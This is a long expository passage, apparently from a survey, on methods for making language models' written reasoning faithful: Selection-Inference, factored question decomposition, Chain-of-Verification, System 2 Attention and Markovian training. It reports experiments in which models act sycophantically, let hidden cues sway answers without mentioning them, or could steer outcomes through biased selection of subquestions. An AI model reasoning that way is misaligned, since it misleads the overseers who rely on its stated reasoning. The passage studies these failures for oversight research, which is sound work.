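The system consists of four language models, each fine-tuned separately from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. In the researchers' opening example, the question is which of four measures would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The options are giving pilots feedback, giving passengers flight information, adding aircraft and adding runways. The context has three statements:

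1. A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
2. Airports have runways for airplanes.
3. As the number of pathways increases, congestion in the area usually decreases.

The selection model reads all of this and outputs only sentence labels, here the labels of statements 1 and 2. Ordinary code then replaces the labels with the sentences they stand for. The selection model cannot pass on an invented fact, because an invented fact has no label.

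The inference model receives statements 1 and 2, but not the question or the options, and infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The selection model then picks this new statement and statement 3, from which the inference model infers that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion.

Hiding the question makes a model less likely to write inferences that fit the question but don't follow from the premises. Creswell and Shanahan compared their system with EntailmentWriter, an earlier model that has access to the question while it writes its inferences. In one logic puzzle where the question was about a cat, EntailmentWriter took the premises "All nice things are young" and "The cow is nice" and concluded that the cat is nice, which does not follow.

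*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) formalizes this contrast. Let e₁ be the prompt, e₂ the written intermediate step, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) the model's next output. Reasoning is perfectly stepwise if f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every prompt, meaning the output depends only on the written step, and perfectly skip-step if f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁), meaning it depends only on the prompt. The inference model in Selection-Inference is not given e₁, so the question can affect its output only through which statements are selected.

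After each inference, a model called the halter checks whether the answer is known, using a prompt that contains the question and the latest inference. If its output is no, the system runs another step. If its output is yes, the halter receives a second prompt with the inference and the options, but without the question, and picks the option that matches the inference most closely. In the example, it picks adding runways. If the system reaches its step limit without a yes, it returns "Unknown".

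The fourth model, the value function, helps choose among alternative traces. The selection model samples its output, so repeated runs can take different routes through the same context. The value function takes the context, the question and a partial trace, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, meaning both logically sound and on the shortest known proof. Its training data include correct traces and corrupted copies, in which the researchers replaced one supporting statement with a random one and had the inference model continue from there.

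The system uses these estimates in a beam search. It generates P candidate first steps and keeps the best B. It then extends each of those in P ways, scores the B × P results (15 traces if B = 3 and P = 5), and again keeps the best B. It repeats this until every trace has halted.

### Accuracy, invented facts and missing context

Creswell and Shanahan tested the system on two datasets. In ProofWriter, which consists of artificial puzzles, the system must decide whether a statement is true given facts and rules such as "If something is blue then it sees the rabbit". They adapted the second dataset, EntailmentBankQA, from grade-school science questions. In Task 1 the context contains only the facts needed for the answer, and in Task 2 it also contains irrelevant ones.

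The table compares the system with two baselines. In the first, a single model writes a proof and then the answer. In the second, a single model is given the question and writes the proof, and the halter and the search are the same as in the full system.

| System | ProofWriter | Science, Task 1 | Science, Task 2 | Task 2 problems with invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer from one model | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% | 60% |
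| Proof from one model, halter and search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection-Inference and halter | 78.3% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 0% |
| Selection-Inference, halter and search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% | 0% |

Much of the accuracy comes from the search. On ProofWriter problems that need five steps, it raised Selection-Inference's score from 38.4% to 63.4%. The baseline with the same halter and search did about as well on Task 1 and better on Task 2, so the accuracy did not come from restricting the inference. The restriction instead kept made-up premises out of the trace. Selection-Inference used invented facts in at most 1% of the science problems, and Creswell and Shanahan think these were probably formatting errors by the selection model. On ProofWriter, even the baselines rarely invented facts.

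Letting the system return "Unknown" was also useful. On only the science questions it chose to answer, its accuracy rose to 87.5% for Task 1 and 83.7% for Task 2.

To check whether answers depended on the context, the researchers gave the models the context of a different science question. Selection-Inference without search answered 9.4% of Task 1 correctly, compared with 30.0% for the baseline model, which writes a proof and answer together. This comparison slightly favors Selection-Inference because it can return "Unknown", whereas the baseline has to answer, and guessing among four options would already score 25%. The drop from each model's score with the right context is a better measure, and it was 63.0 percentage points for Selection-Inference and 34.6 for the baseline.

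A second test, on ProofWriter, kept the rules but removed the facts, which made a valid proof impossible. The baseline still scored 61.2%, only about 4 points less than before. Selection-Inference returned "Unknown" on 69.7% of the problems and answered 29.5% correctly, so almost every answer it did give was right, even though no valid trace could have led to it. A rule that ends in "then it sees the rabbit" suggests a conclusion even without the facts, and Selection-Inference seems to have used some of these clues too.

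### Where the guarantee stops

The labels guarantee that a trace is connected, provided the selection model keeps to the format, but nothing guarantees that each inference is correct. Given the right statements, the inference model was almost perfect on ProofWriter, but on the science questions its output was close enough to the reference in only 64% of cases. That figure is based on an automatic similarity score, so some of the remaining outputs may be acceptable rewordings.

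One trace shows that the system can accept an invalid inference. The question was what type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator. The selection model picked two statements, that air around the equator receives direct sunlight and that air masses formed close to the ocean are humid. From these, the inference model concluded that air masses formed close to the ocean receive direct sunlight, which does not follow, since most of the ocean is not near the equator. Two more steps led to the conclusion that such air would be warm. The halter chose "moist and warm", which is correct, and the value function ranked this trace above all others for three-step problems in Task 1.

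The halter's choice is a separate weak point. The last inference in that trace was that the air was warm, with nothing about moisture, but the halter had to choose between "moist and warm" and "dry and warm". It must have relied on the word "ocean" or its own knowledge, or guessed. In another case, the last inference was that more specialised cells in the body lead to the destruction of more microbes. The halter matched this to "creating recessive genes in the microbes" even though "producing chemicals that destroy the microbes" was an option. A reader can at least see that this answer doesn't come from the trace.

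Withholding the question from the halter's second prompt may not hide much, because the answer options can reveal the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has a model answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. The halter's second prompt contains an inference as well as the options. On ProofWriter, the halter's prompt includes the question itself. Creswell and Shanahan point out that the question alone would give only 50% accuracy there, because the dataset pairs every statement with its negation.

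The selection model sees the question and the options from the start, so it can select statements that support an answer it already favours. Suppose the airport context also said that new runways attract more flights. A selection model that favoured adding runways could leave this statement out, and the trace would look the same as it does now, with every inference following from its selection. The same could happen if the question came with a professor's note in favour of one option. The value function also reads the question, so it could prefer traces that lead to the expected answer. Neither context test would detect this, since both change the context but not the question.

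The selection model would then be a dominant selector, like the one in the Iran review. The modules are less likely to develop a private code because, as in FRESH, they were trained separately. Creswell and Shanahan trained each model on reference proofs and never trained the whole system to get the final answer right.

Both versions of Selection-Inference also assume they are given a context with all the necessary facts. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that this is unlikely in most real settings and suggest adding a search tool. Such a tool would normally use the question to select what to retrieve, so it would be another selector.

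### Later systems that validate premises

*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) relies less on a selector that knows the goal. It uses a list of facts and rules to decide whether a hypothesis is true, false or unknown. A language model starts from one fact and finds the rules whose conditions that fact at least partly meets. A separate call applies one of these rules to the fact. If a condition is still missing, another call searches for it among the given and already derived facts. Each step therefore uses exactly one rule and yields at most one new fact, which a further call compares with the hypothesis.

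The hypothesis also affects the order of the search, but through a fixed program that ranks facts and rules by their overlap with it. Anyone can inspect that ranking, unlike a language model's choice. The order can still affect the result, because the system returns "Unknown" if it finds no answer within a set number of steps.

He and Roy reran Selection-Inference on newer models. With GPT-4o, it averaged 70.4% over five sets of logic problems, slightly below the 72.0% of an ordinary chain of thought. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it still beat the chain of thought, 55.8% to 51.2%. Separating selection from inference therefore no longer improved accuracy in the stronger model. A systematic search still helped a great deal, with LogicTree reaching 95.6% with GPT-4o.

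A model can also validate statements before it starts solving a problem. In *Audit-of-Understanding*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) use three prompts for mathematical word problems. They first ask the model to list the facts, assumptions and subgoals that a solution needs. They then ask it to label each item "supported" or "missing", judging only by what the question states or clearly implies. Finally, they ask it to answer using only the supported items.

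They prove that if the labels are always right, no unsupported premise can enter the reasoning behind the answer. For imperfect labels, they bound the extra error by the sum of two terms. One grows with the rate at which unsupported premises pass the audit, and the other grows with the rate at which the audit rejects premises the solution needs.

The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the question and the supported premises, but the prompts do not enforce this. The solving prompt contains the full list, including the items marked "missing", and the model is only told not to use them. The prompt also contains the original question, so a professor's note in the question would still be in the context. The same model also does the auditing in these experiments. The experiments measure only accuracy, which for Mistral-7B was 4 to 8 points higher than with an ordinary chain of thought.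 They do not measure how often the model used a premise it had rejected.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method for detecting errors that spread through a chain a model has already written. If step 4 is wrong and step 5 follows correctly from it, a judge that reads the whole chain may accept step 5. ARES judges each claim using only the given facts and the earlier claims that have passed.

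A language model estimates the probability that these premises entail the claim, and ARES adds the claim to the premises with that probability. ARES repeats this process many times and averages the estimates. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.8, and the next claim has a probability of 0.9 if the premises include the first and 0.1 if they don't. The second claim's score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

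For a chain with m derived claims, N ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) repetitions are enough to bring every score within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten claims with ε = δ = 0.1, 265 repetitions are enough. This guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in the model's estimates of entailment.

ARES worked best on long artificial chains. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its F1 score was 90.3%, compared with 62.8% when the same model judged each chain as a whole. On PRMBench, a set of more natural mathematical reasoning, ARES scored 64.0% and whole-chain judging scored 64.3%. The ARES paper notes that errors spread less in natural chains, which leaves ARES less to correct.

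ARES doesn't restrict what the model sees when it writes the chain, so a post hoc chain could still pass every check. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, notes that a step can be unfaithful to the documents even if it reflects the model's actual process.

*GRIP* (Teng, 2026) restricts the evidence but leaves the question fully visible. At each step, it retrieves a passage, cuts it to a short span, and has a separate model check that the passage supports the span. It then compresses the span into four numbers and adds random noise, so that only about 2 to 4 bits get through. This channel is meant to be too narrow to repeat what the question already contains. The text of the span becomes available only in later steps.

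The answers did depend on this channel. When Teng replaced the four numbers with values drawn at random from other cases, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, fell by 35.3 points. The equivalent change lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in a control system that received the spans as ordinary text. But the model still has the whole question when it answers, so it can still use the shortcut.

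Hiding the question from GRIP's answering model lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points across five datasets. Selection-Inference can hide the question from its inference model because that model receives complete sentences and the halter matches the conclusion to the question. GRIP's answering model has to both draw the conclusion and match it to the question, and without the question it has only four noisy numbers and the text from earlier steps.

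## Does answering subquestions separately make reasoning more faithful?

Selection-Inference selects facts from the context it is given. Often the context doesn't contain the facts, and the model has to recall them from training. A designer can then use factored decomposition, in which the model splits the question into subquestions and answers each one in a fresh context that omits the original question. A model given only "When did this band form?" has no information about which year would suit the user.

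### Factored cognition

Answering subquestions separately started as a way to organise human work. Ought (2018), a non-profit, used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent pieces of reasoning. In a talk that year, Andreas Stuhlmüller described a tree of workspaces, each holding one question that one person works on for perhaps 15 minutes. That person can take notes, reply, or pose subquestions, which other people answer in their own workspaces. Only questions, answers and pointers to longer material, such as a novel, pass between workspaces.

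Since nobody works on the problem for long, nobody develops an understanding of it that isn't in the record. A harmful conclusion would have to come from a series of written steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller thought this was far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than a system trained only on its results. The plan was to train models to imitate the individual steps.

Some problems may be hard to divide this way. Stuhlmüller's example was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader can solve using concepts learned in the earlier chapters. It was unclear how a series of people with 15 minutes each could replace that slow learning.

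Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) connects factored cognition to process-based oversight. In outcome-based training, developers adjust a whole system until its results score well. In a process-based system, people understand each part's role and judge the part by how well it fills that role. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't and summarise the rest. Ought warns that training all the parts together towards one overall score soon changes what each part does, as happened with the selectors and predictors that developed a private code during joint training.

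### From question to subquestions and back

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, turned the idea into a way of prompting a single language model:

1. **Decomposition.** The model reads the question and the answer options and writes a list of subquestions. A subquestion can refer to the answer to another one.
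2. **Answering.** Each subquestion without such a reference goes to the model in a context of its own. That context contains instructions and worked examples, but neither the original question nor the other subquestions.
3. **Updating.** The model gets the answers back and rewrites the list. It can copy a subquestion, remove it, or replace a reference with the answer it now has. Answering and updating alternate until the model signals that it has enough information.
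4. **Recomposition.** The model receives the original question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers, and picks an option.

In one sample, the question is "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The model asked when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004 in separate contexts, and chose "Yes". Neither subquestion depended on the other, so neither had to be updated. If the question had been whether Paramore's singer was born before The Shins formed, the subquestions might have included "Who is Paramore's singer?" and "When was that person born?" The model would have had to answer the first and put the name into the second before sending the second to a fresh context.

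Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared factored decomposition with what they call chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes all the subquestions and answers in a single context that includes the original question. For the two bands, both methods produced the same subquestions and dates, so a reader could not tell the chains apart by their content, but different things could have influenced the dates. Suppose the user had added "I think the answer is No". In the single context, that remark could have led the model to write 2006 as the year The Shins formed. In the factored version, the model would have produced the date in a context that did not include the remark.

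### Results on four sets of questions

The experiments used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The researchers drew 300 questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA, from which they took only yes-or-no questions, and StrategyQA both have questions that need several steps to answer. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

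The next table gives averages over the four tasks. "Direct answer" means the model saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its chain to reach its final answer.

| Measure | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
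| Answers that changed after corruption of the chain | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 points | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when the answer to every example is (A) | −7.1 points | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The methods differed most clearly when the user's message named a wrong option as probably correct and asked what the model thought. This suggestion reduced accuracy by more than 21 points with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, though the model never mentioned the suggestion in the chains that the researchers inspected. With factored decomposition, accuracy fell less than half as much. With both methods that keep the reasoning in a single context, accuracy fell more than it did when the model answered directly.

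The three methods that write a chain did not clearly differ under the "always (A)" bias. The bias barely affected ordinary chains, so decomposition had little to improve, and the researchers attributed the small gain for factored decomposition to noise. They also had to exclude questions whose correct answer was (A), which removed half the questions from the two tasks with only two options.

Factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy that a chain of thought adds to direct answers. It helped most on questions that divide naturally, such as those in HotpotQA, where it scored 83.0%, compared with 77.0% for direct answers and 87.3% for a chain of thought. On OpenBookQA it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for direct answers. Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the researchers' own summary, expresses "very low confidence" that the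 loss of accuracy would generalise to other settings. These experiments relied on prompting alone, so training a model to decompose questions might reduce the loss.

### Why the protection is only partial

A drop of 9.2 points still means that the user's wrong suggestion often influenced the answer. It could have done so at the start or the end of the process.

The model has already read the whole prompt when it writes the subquestions. "When did The Shins form?" is neutral, but "Didn't The Shins form after Paramore?" would carry the user's opinion into the fresh context. Even with neutral subquestions, the model could slant the result by asking only about evidence for the suggested option. It could also do so in the updating step, where it can drop a subquestion from the list. Such a model would resemble the dominant selector from the Iran review, because it could answer each subquestion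 honestly and still steer the result through its choice of subquestions.

The final recomposition prompt includes the original question, so the suggestion can again influence the answer directly, and the model can disregard subanswers that conflict with it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected this effect to be smaller than if the subanswers themselves were biased, but they did not measure how much of the remaining drop came from the first step and how much from the last. They could have measured this by hiding the suggestion from only the final step.

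Some subquestions also fail because they lack context. A model might ask "How many members did the band have?" without naming the band, so the copy that receives the question can't answer it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model repeat such questions in the same unanswerable form. In other cases, the subanswers supported several options, and the model chose one, sometimes correctly, without explaining why, so something outside the written chain must have determined the choice.

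### Does corrupting the chain measure faithfulness?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used Lanham and colleagues' corruption test, inserting mistakes at three random steps of each chain, one at a time. The test measures whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning, so a chain can do well on it and still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Corrupting the reasoning changed the final answer three times as often with single-context decomposition as with ordinary chain of thought, yet single-context decomposition was also the method most susceptible to a wrong suggestion. Both results make sense if the suggestion biases the subanswers as the model writes them and the final answer then depends heavily on those subanswers.

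Radhakrishnan and colleagues put their test results on a common scale and averaged them into one faithfulness score. Single-context decomposition scored higher than the ordinary chain of thought, though they made no claim about how much each test should count. An overseer worried mainly about hidden influence would rank the ordinary chain of thought higher.

The format of the chain can also affect the results of the corruption test. If a chain contains only two dates, a mistake in either can easily reverse the answer, whereas a chain in ordinary prose may be more redundant. Basu and Chakraborty saw a related effect when they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to break down the signs of sentiment in film reviews one by one. The prompt made answers depend slightly more on each step, raising the share of step deletions that changed the answer from 11.9% to 20.6%, but it also made the reasoning worse, lowering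 accuracy from 95% to 76%.

Later work supports distinguishing reliance from faithfulness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 finding by Lewis-Lim and colleagues that neither a chain's influence on the answer nor its faithfulness implies the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) ran different tests on the same chains. Often, more than 20% of the chains that failed one test because they left out a hint passed another, which replaces the chain with filler text. For one small model and one type of hint, the share was 60%. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes comparing how much the model relies on each step with how much support the step appears to give the answer. A step would lower the score if the model relied on it heavily but it appeared to give the answer little support.

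A lower rate of bias can also be misleading. In one experiment, users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, language technology or politics. An unbiased model would have disagreed with them half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with a chain of thought. But in its ordinary chains of thought, the model openly discussed the user's views and tried to match them, so its sycophancy was visible in the reasoning. With factored decomposition, it probably disagreed more often only because it failed to write subquestions that would have revealed those views. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore did not count the result as evidence of greater faithfulness.

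### Hiding a draft from its checker

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses separate contexts for a different purpose, to reduce factual errors. The model drafts a response, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them, and then revises. In the paper's example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model generates the question of where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and removes her name.

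The versions of the method differ in what the model can see while it answers the checking questions. The table shows results for Llama 65B on two kinds of list question and on short biographies. List scores are the share of names that were correct, and biography scores are the share of facts that a reference source supports.

| Version | What the model sees while checking | Easier lists | Harder lists | Biographies |
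|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | – | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | All the questions | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | One question | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with an explicit comparison | One question | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on both kinds of list. Also separating the questions from each other made no consistent difference, though each test had only about 55 questions. On the biographies, adding a step in which the model compares each checked fact with the draft gave the largest gain over the factored version. That step and the final revision both need the draft in context, so the method does not guarantee that the answer follows from the checks. The method also shortened the lists. On the easier questions, the two-step version reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced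 the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found evidence that a subquestion's wording can undo the isolation by repeating the draft's claim, as in "Was Clinton born in New York?" instead of "Where was Clinton born?" On the harder lists, the factored version scored 19% with yes-or-no questions and 22% with open ones. When the model could see the draft, both kinds scored 15%. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question, whether it was true or false.

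### Rewriting the prompt

System 2 Attention removes opinions and irrelevant material from the prompt before the model answers. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) describes it as two calls to the same model. The first call rewrites the prompt without this material, and the second answers from the rewritten prompt alone.

In one example, a user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and added that it might be Johnny Depp. Llama-2-70B-chat agreed and invented details about Depp's role in the band. When the prompt was rewritten to keep only the question, the model correctly named Keanu Reeves.

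Weston and Sukhbaatar tested System 2 Attention on 200 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or rejected one. The model got 62.8% right with the original prompts, 80.3% with System 2 Attention, and 82.0% when the researchers removed the user's opinions from the prompts. It got 71.7% right with the original prompts and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way.

In another version, the model saw both the original prompt and the rewritten one, and scored 74.5%. The opinion in the original prompt still affected its answer. The difference between single-context and factored decomposition is similar, and the result suggests that hiding text from the model works better than adding a cleaner copy.

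The model that does the rewriting still reads the opinion. It could leave a trace of the opinion in x′, or remove something the answer needs, which can't then be recovered from x′. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that the rewrite sometimes fails. The rewrite also discards correct opinions. When the user suggested the correct answer, the model did better with the original prompt than with no opinion, and System 2 Attention lost that advantage.

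### Newer models still respond to what they can see

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which predates reasoning models. Later experiments have studied whether newer models can ignore text in their context. If they can, separate contexts would be unnecessary.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Neither is a reasoning model. They wrote 65 scenarios, each in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one version that mentioned neither. They measured the log-odds of "yes"; a shift of 1.34 multiplies the odds by nearly four. The next table shows how far each model's decision was, on average, from the one it made when race and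 gender weren't mentioned.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender visible | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, with an instruction to decide as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted scenario added to the same context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models disregard the information moved their decisions further from those they made without seeing it. The redacted scenario removed the detectable preference for particular groups, but the decisions were still far from those the models made when given the same text in a fresh context.

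Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The copy cannot respond to details the prompt leaves out, the same guarantee factored decomposition gives for subquestions. But the models made familiar mistakes in writing the prompts. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either in its calls, but a third of its calls used gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model sent the details of a case but left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. The models usually accepted the copy's decision. When a model overrode it, a reader could see that the decision had changed after the model considered the information withheld from the copy.

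Reasoning models have the same difficulty with wrong drafts. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on difficult problems, with and without a failed attempt in the context. They told the models to verify the attempt first. On a hard subset of a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed attempt lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. On the 2025 subset, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7%. These subsets contain only 10 and 13 problems, but most models did worse with a failed attempt in the context on most of the eight tasks.

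Labelling the draft as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts still resembled the failed one. Having a model filter or rewrite the draft helped, but the results were still worse than when the context had never contained the draft.

More reasoning does not necessarily help either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls an estimate towards it, and found that extra deliberation did not reduce the effect. Reasoning models do seem more likely to mention what influenced them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an experiment by Chua and Evans (2025) in which reasoning models mentioned planted cues in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. But in the paper's own search for biases that nobody had planted, a reasoning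 model and an ordinary model with the same base each had three that they did not mention. The suggested answers in the decomposition experiments were also planted cues, so those results may not extend to biases that nobody planted.

Developers could try to make the model itself less sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that deleting a tiny set of weights did this in open models, but also made them respond less to corrections from reliable sources. Withholding an opinion from the model doesn't affect its ability to use other information.

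Some current systems hide a model's reasoning from a checker. In *OpenSkill* (2026), a framework in which AI agents develop new skills, the model that writes tests can open the files another model produced but cannot read that model's conversation, reasoning or code. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends a similar separation for reviewing documents, partly because a fresh session is much shorter. Both are meant to catch errors in the finished work, and neither makes the hidden reasoning more faithful.

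A fresh context does not make a copy of the model an independent checker, because the copy has the same weights and may make the same factual errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for Chain-of-Verification, which can confirm an error when the model has no outside source. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions when they check their own work or that of a related model. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker from a different model family.

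## What if the answer must come from the chain alone?

Factored decomposition hides the question while the model answers each subquestion, but the last step brings the question back, along with any opinion the user added. A designer can instead remove the question permanently once the model has finished its chain, so that the answer has to come from the chain. Ordinary chains are poorly suited to this because a model that still has the question in its context doesn't need to repeat figures from it or complete the last calculation. The model therefore has to learn to write chains that work without the question.

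### Markovian training

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer from its chain alone. A process is Markovian if what happens next depends only on its present state, which here is the chain. The model reads a question, writes a chain of limited length, and then predicts the answer with only the chain in its context. The limit was between 50 and 150 tokens, depending on the task.

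Each chain earns a reward:

R = ln π(ans|CoT) − ln π′(ans|CoT′)

The first term is the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer after reading only its own chain. The second term is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model with its weights from before training. CoT′ is the frozen copy's chain for the same question, and π′ is its prediction from that chain. The reward therefore measures how much more the new chain helps than one from the original model.

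In one question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the model must find the difference, which is 108 pounds. If the model gives 108 a probability of 0.6 after reading its chain, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the reward is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1, or about 1.79. If the model instead gives 108 a probability of 0.05, the reward is about −0.69.

Training repeats these steps:

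1. The model reads a question and writes several chains.
2. The system removes the question, and the same model estimates the probability of the correct answer from each chain.
3. The system subtracts the frozen copy's result to get the rewards, then rescales them within the batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. An update makes the chains with above-average rewards more likely. It also makes the model better at predicting correct answers from its chains.

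The update in step 4 has two parts because the same weights write the chain and read it:

gradient of the expected reward = E[R × ∂ ln u(CoT|q)/∂θ] + E[∂ ln π(ans|CoT)/∂θ]

Here u(CoT|q) is the probability of writing the chain after reading question q, and θ is the model's weights. The first part is REINFORCE, the method Lei and colleagues used for their selector, with a reward instead of a cost. It trains the model to write chains, while the second part trains it to read them.

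The system also subtracts a penalty for chains that drift from what the frozen copy would write, which is meant to keep them in ordinary language. The penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

### Accuracy and dependence on the chain

To measure the effect of removing the question, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model the same way but left the question in its context when it answered. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the chain-only model lost than the second model when the researchers corrupted the chains.

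| Task | Before training | Chain only | Chain and question | Extra loss from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| Questions on academic subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |

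On average, the chain-only model scored 66.6% and the model with the question scored 70.2%. The differences on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and addition are within the margin of error, so the chain-only model is clearly worse only on GSM8K and MMLU. Training details may explain some of that gap. A version of Markovian training without the second part of the gradient scored 62.2% on GSM8K, almost as much as the model with the question, although it did worse on MMLU, at 46.6%.

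Much of the improvement from training comes from making better use of the limited space in the chain. Given 15 numbers to add, the untrained model filled its chain with general advice, such as grouping the numbers in twos or threes, and never added them. The trained model kept a running total (48, 83, 141 and so on) until it reached 761. Viteri and colleagues also trained models to continue Wikipedia articles from a 50-token chain. For an article about cell death, the trained model's chain summarised the passage, while the untrained model's chain described the passage's formal style.

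The method does not always work. Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K with the same training, but it never learned the addition task and finished at 0.5%.

To corrupt the chains, Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens at random, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from the beginning or end, each at five levels of severity. The chain-only model lost more accuracy than the model that also saw the question on every task except addition. This is expected, since the other model can go back to the question when its chain is damaged. On GSM8K the gap was only 5.3 points, which suggests that the model with the question also relied heavily on its chain. On ARC-Challenge it was 25 points, so that model could often answer from the question when its chain was unusable.

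Addition is an exception because the chain matters about equally to both models. Replacing 20% of the chain's characters eliminated about half of the correct answers for both models, because every digit of the running total affects the result. The model with the question was slightly more sensitive, and Viteri and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble reconciling the intact question with a garbled calculation.

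As training made the chains more useful to Llama, it also made them more useful to three other models. Viteri and colleagues tested this by giving Llama's GSM8K chains to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and weaker GPT-2, and measuring how well each model predicted the correct answer.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

With the question removed, a professor's note in it can affect the answer only through the words of the chain. In Jia and colleagues' terms, completeness holds exactly for the answering step, because the model's prediction depends only on the chain. The reward also promotes sufficiency. The average of −ln π(ans|CoT) is an upper bound on the entropy H(ans|CoT), so training that reduces this average lowers the bound on the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the chain.

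Even when the answer must come from the chain alone, the model could settle on an answer while reading the question and then write a chain to justify it. Altering the chain would still alter the answer. Viteri and colleagues accept this and do not claim full faithfulness. They argue that the length limit and the penalty for unusual text make such a justification unlikely. They also argue that the chain gives the model computation it needs for problems it can't solve while reading.

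The length limit and the penalty are weak defences here. The shortest chain that makes the answer easy to predict just states the answer, and "The answer is (C)" is ordinary text. Neither measure prevents a model from surrounding that statement with plausible reasons. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, warn that forcing the chain alone to determine the answer can produce chains that reveal it.

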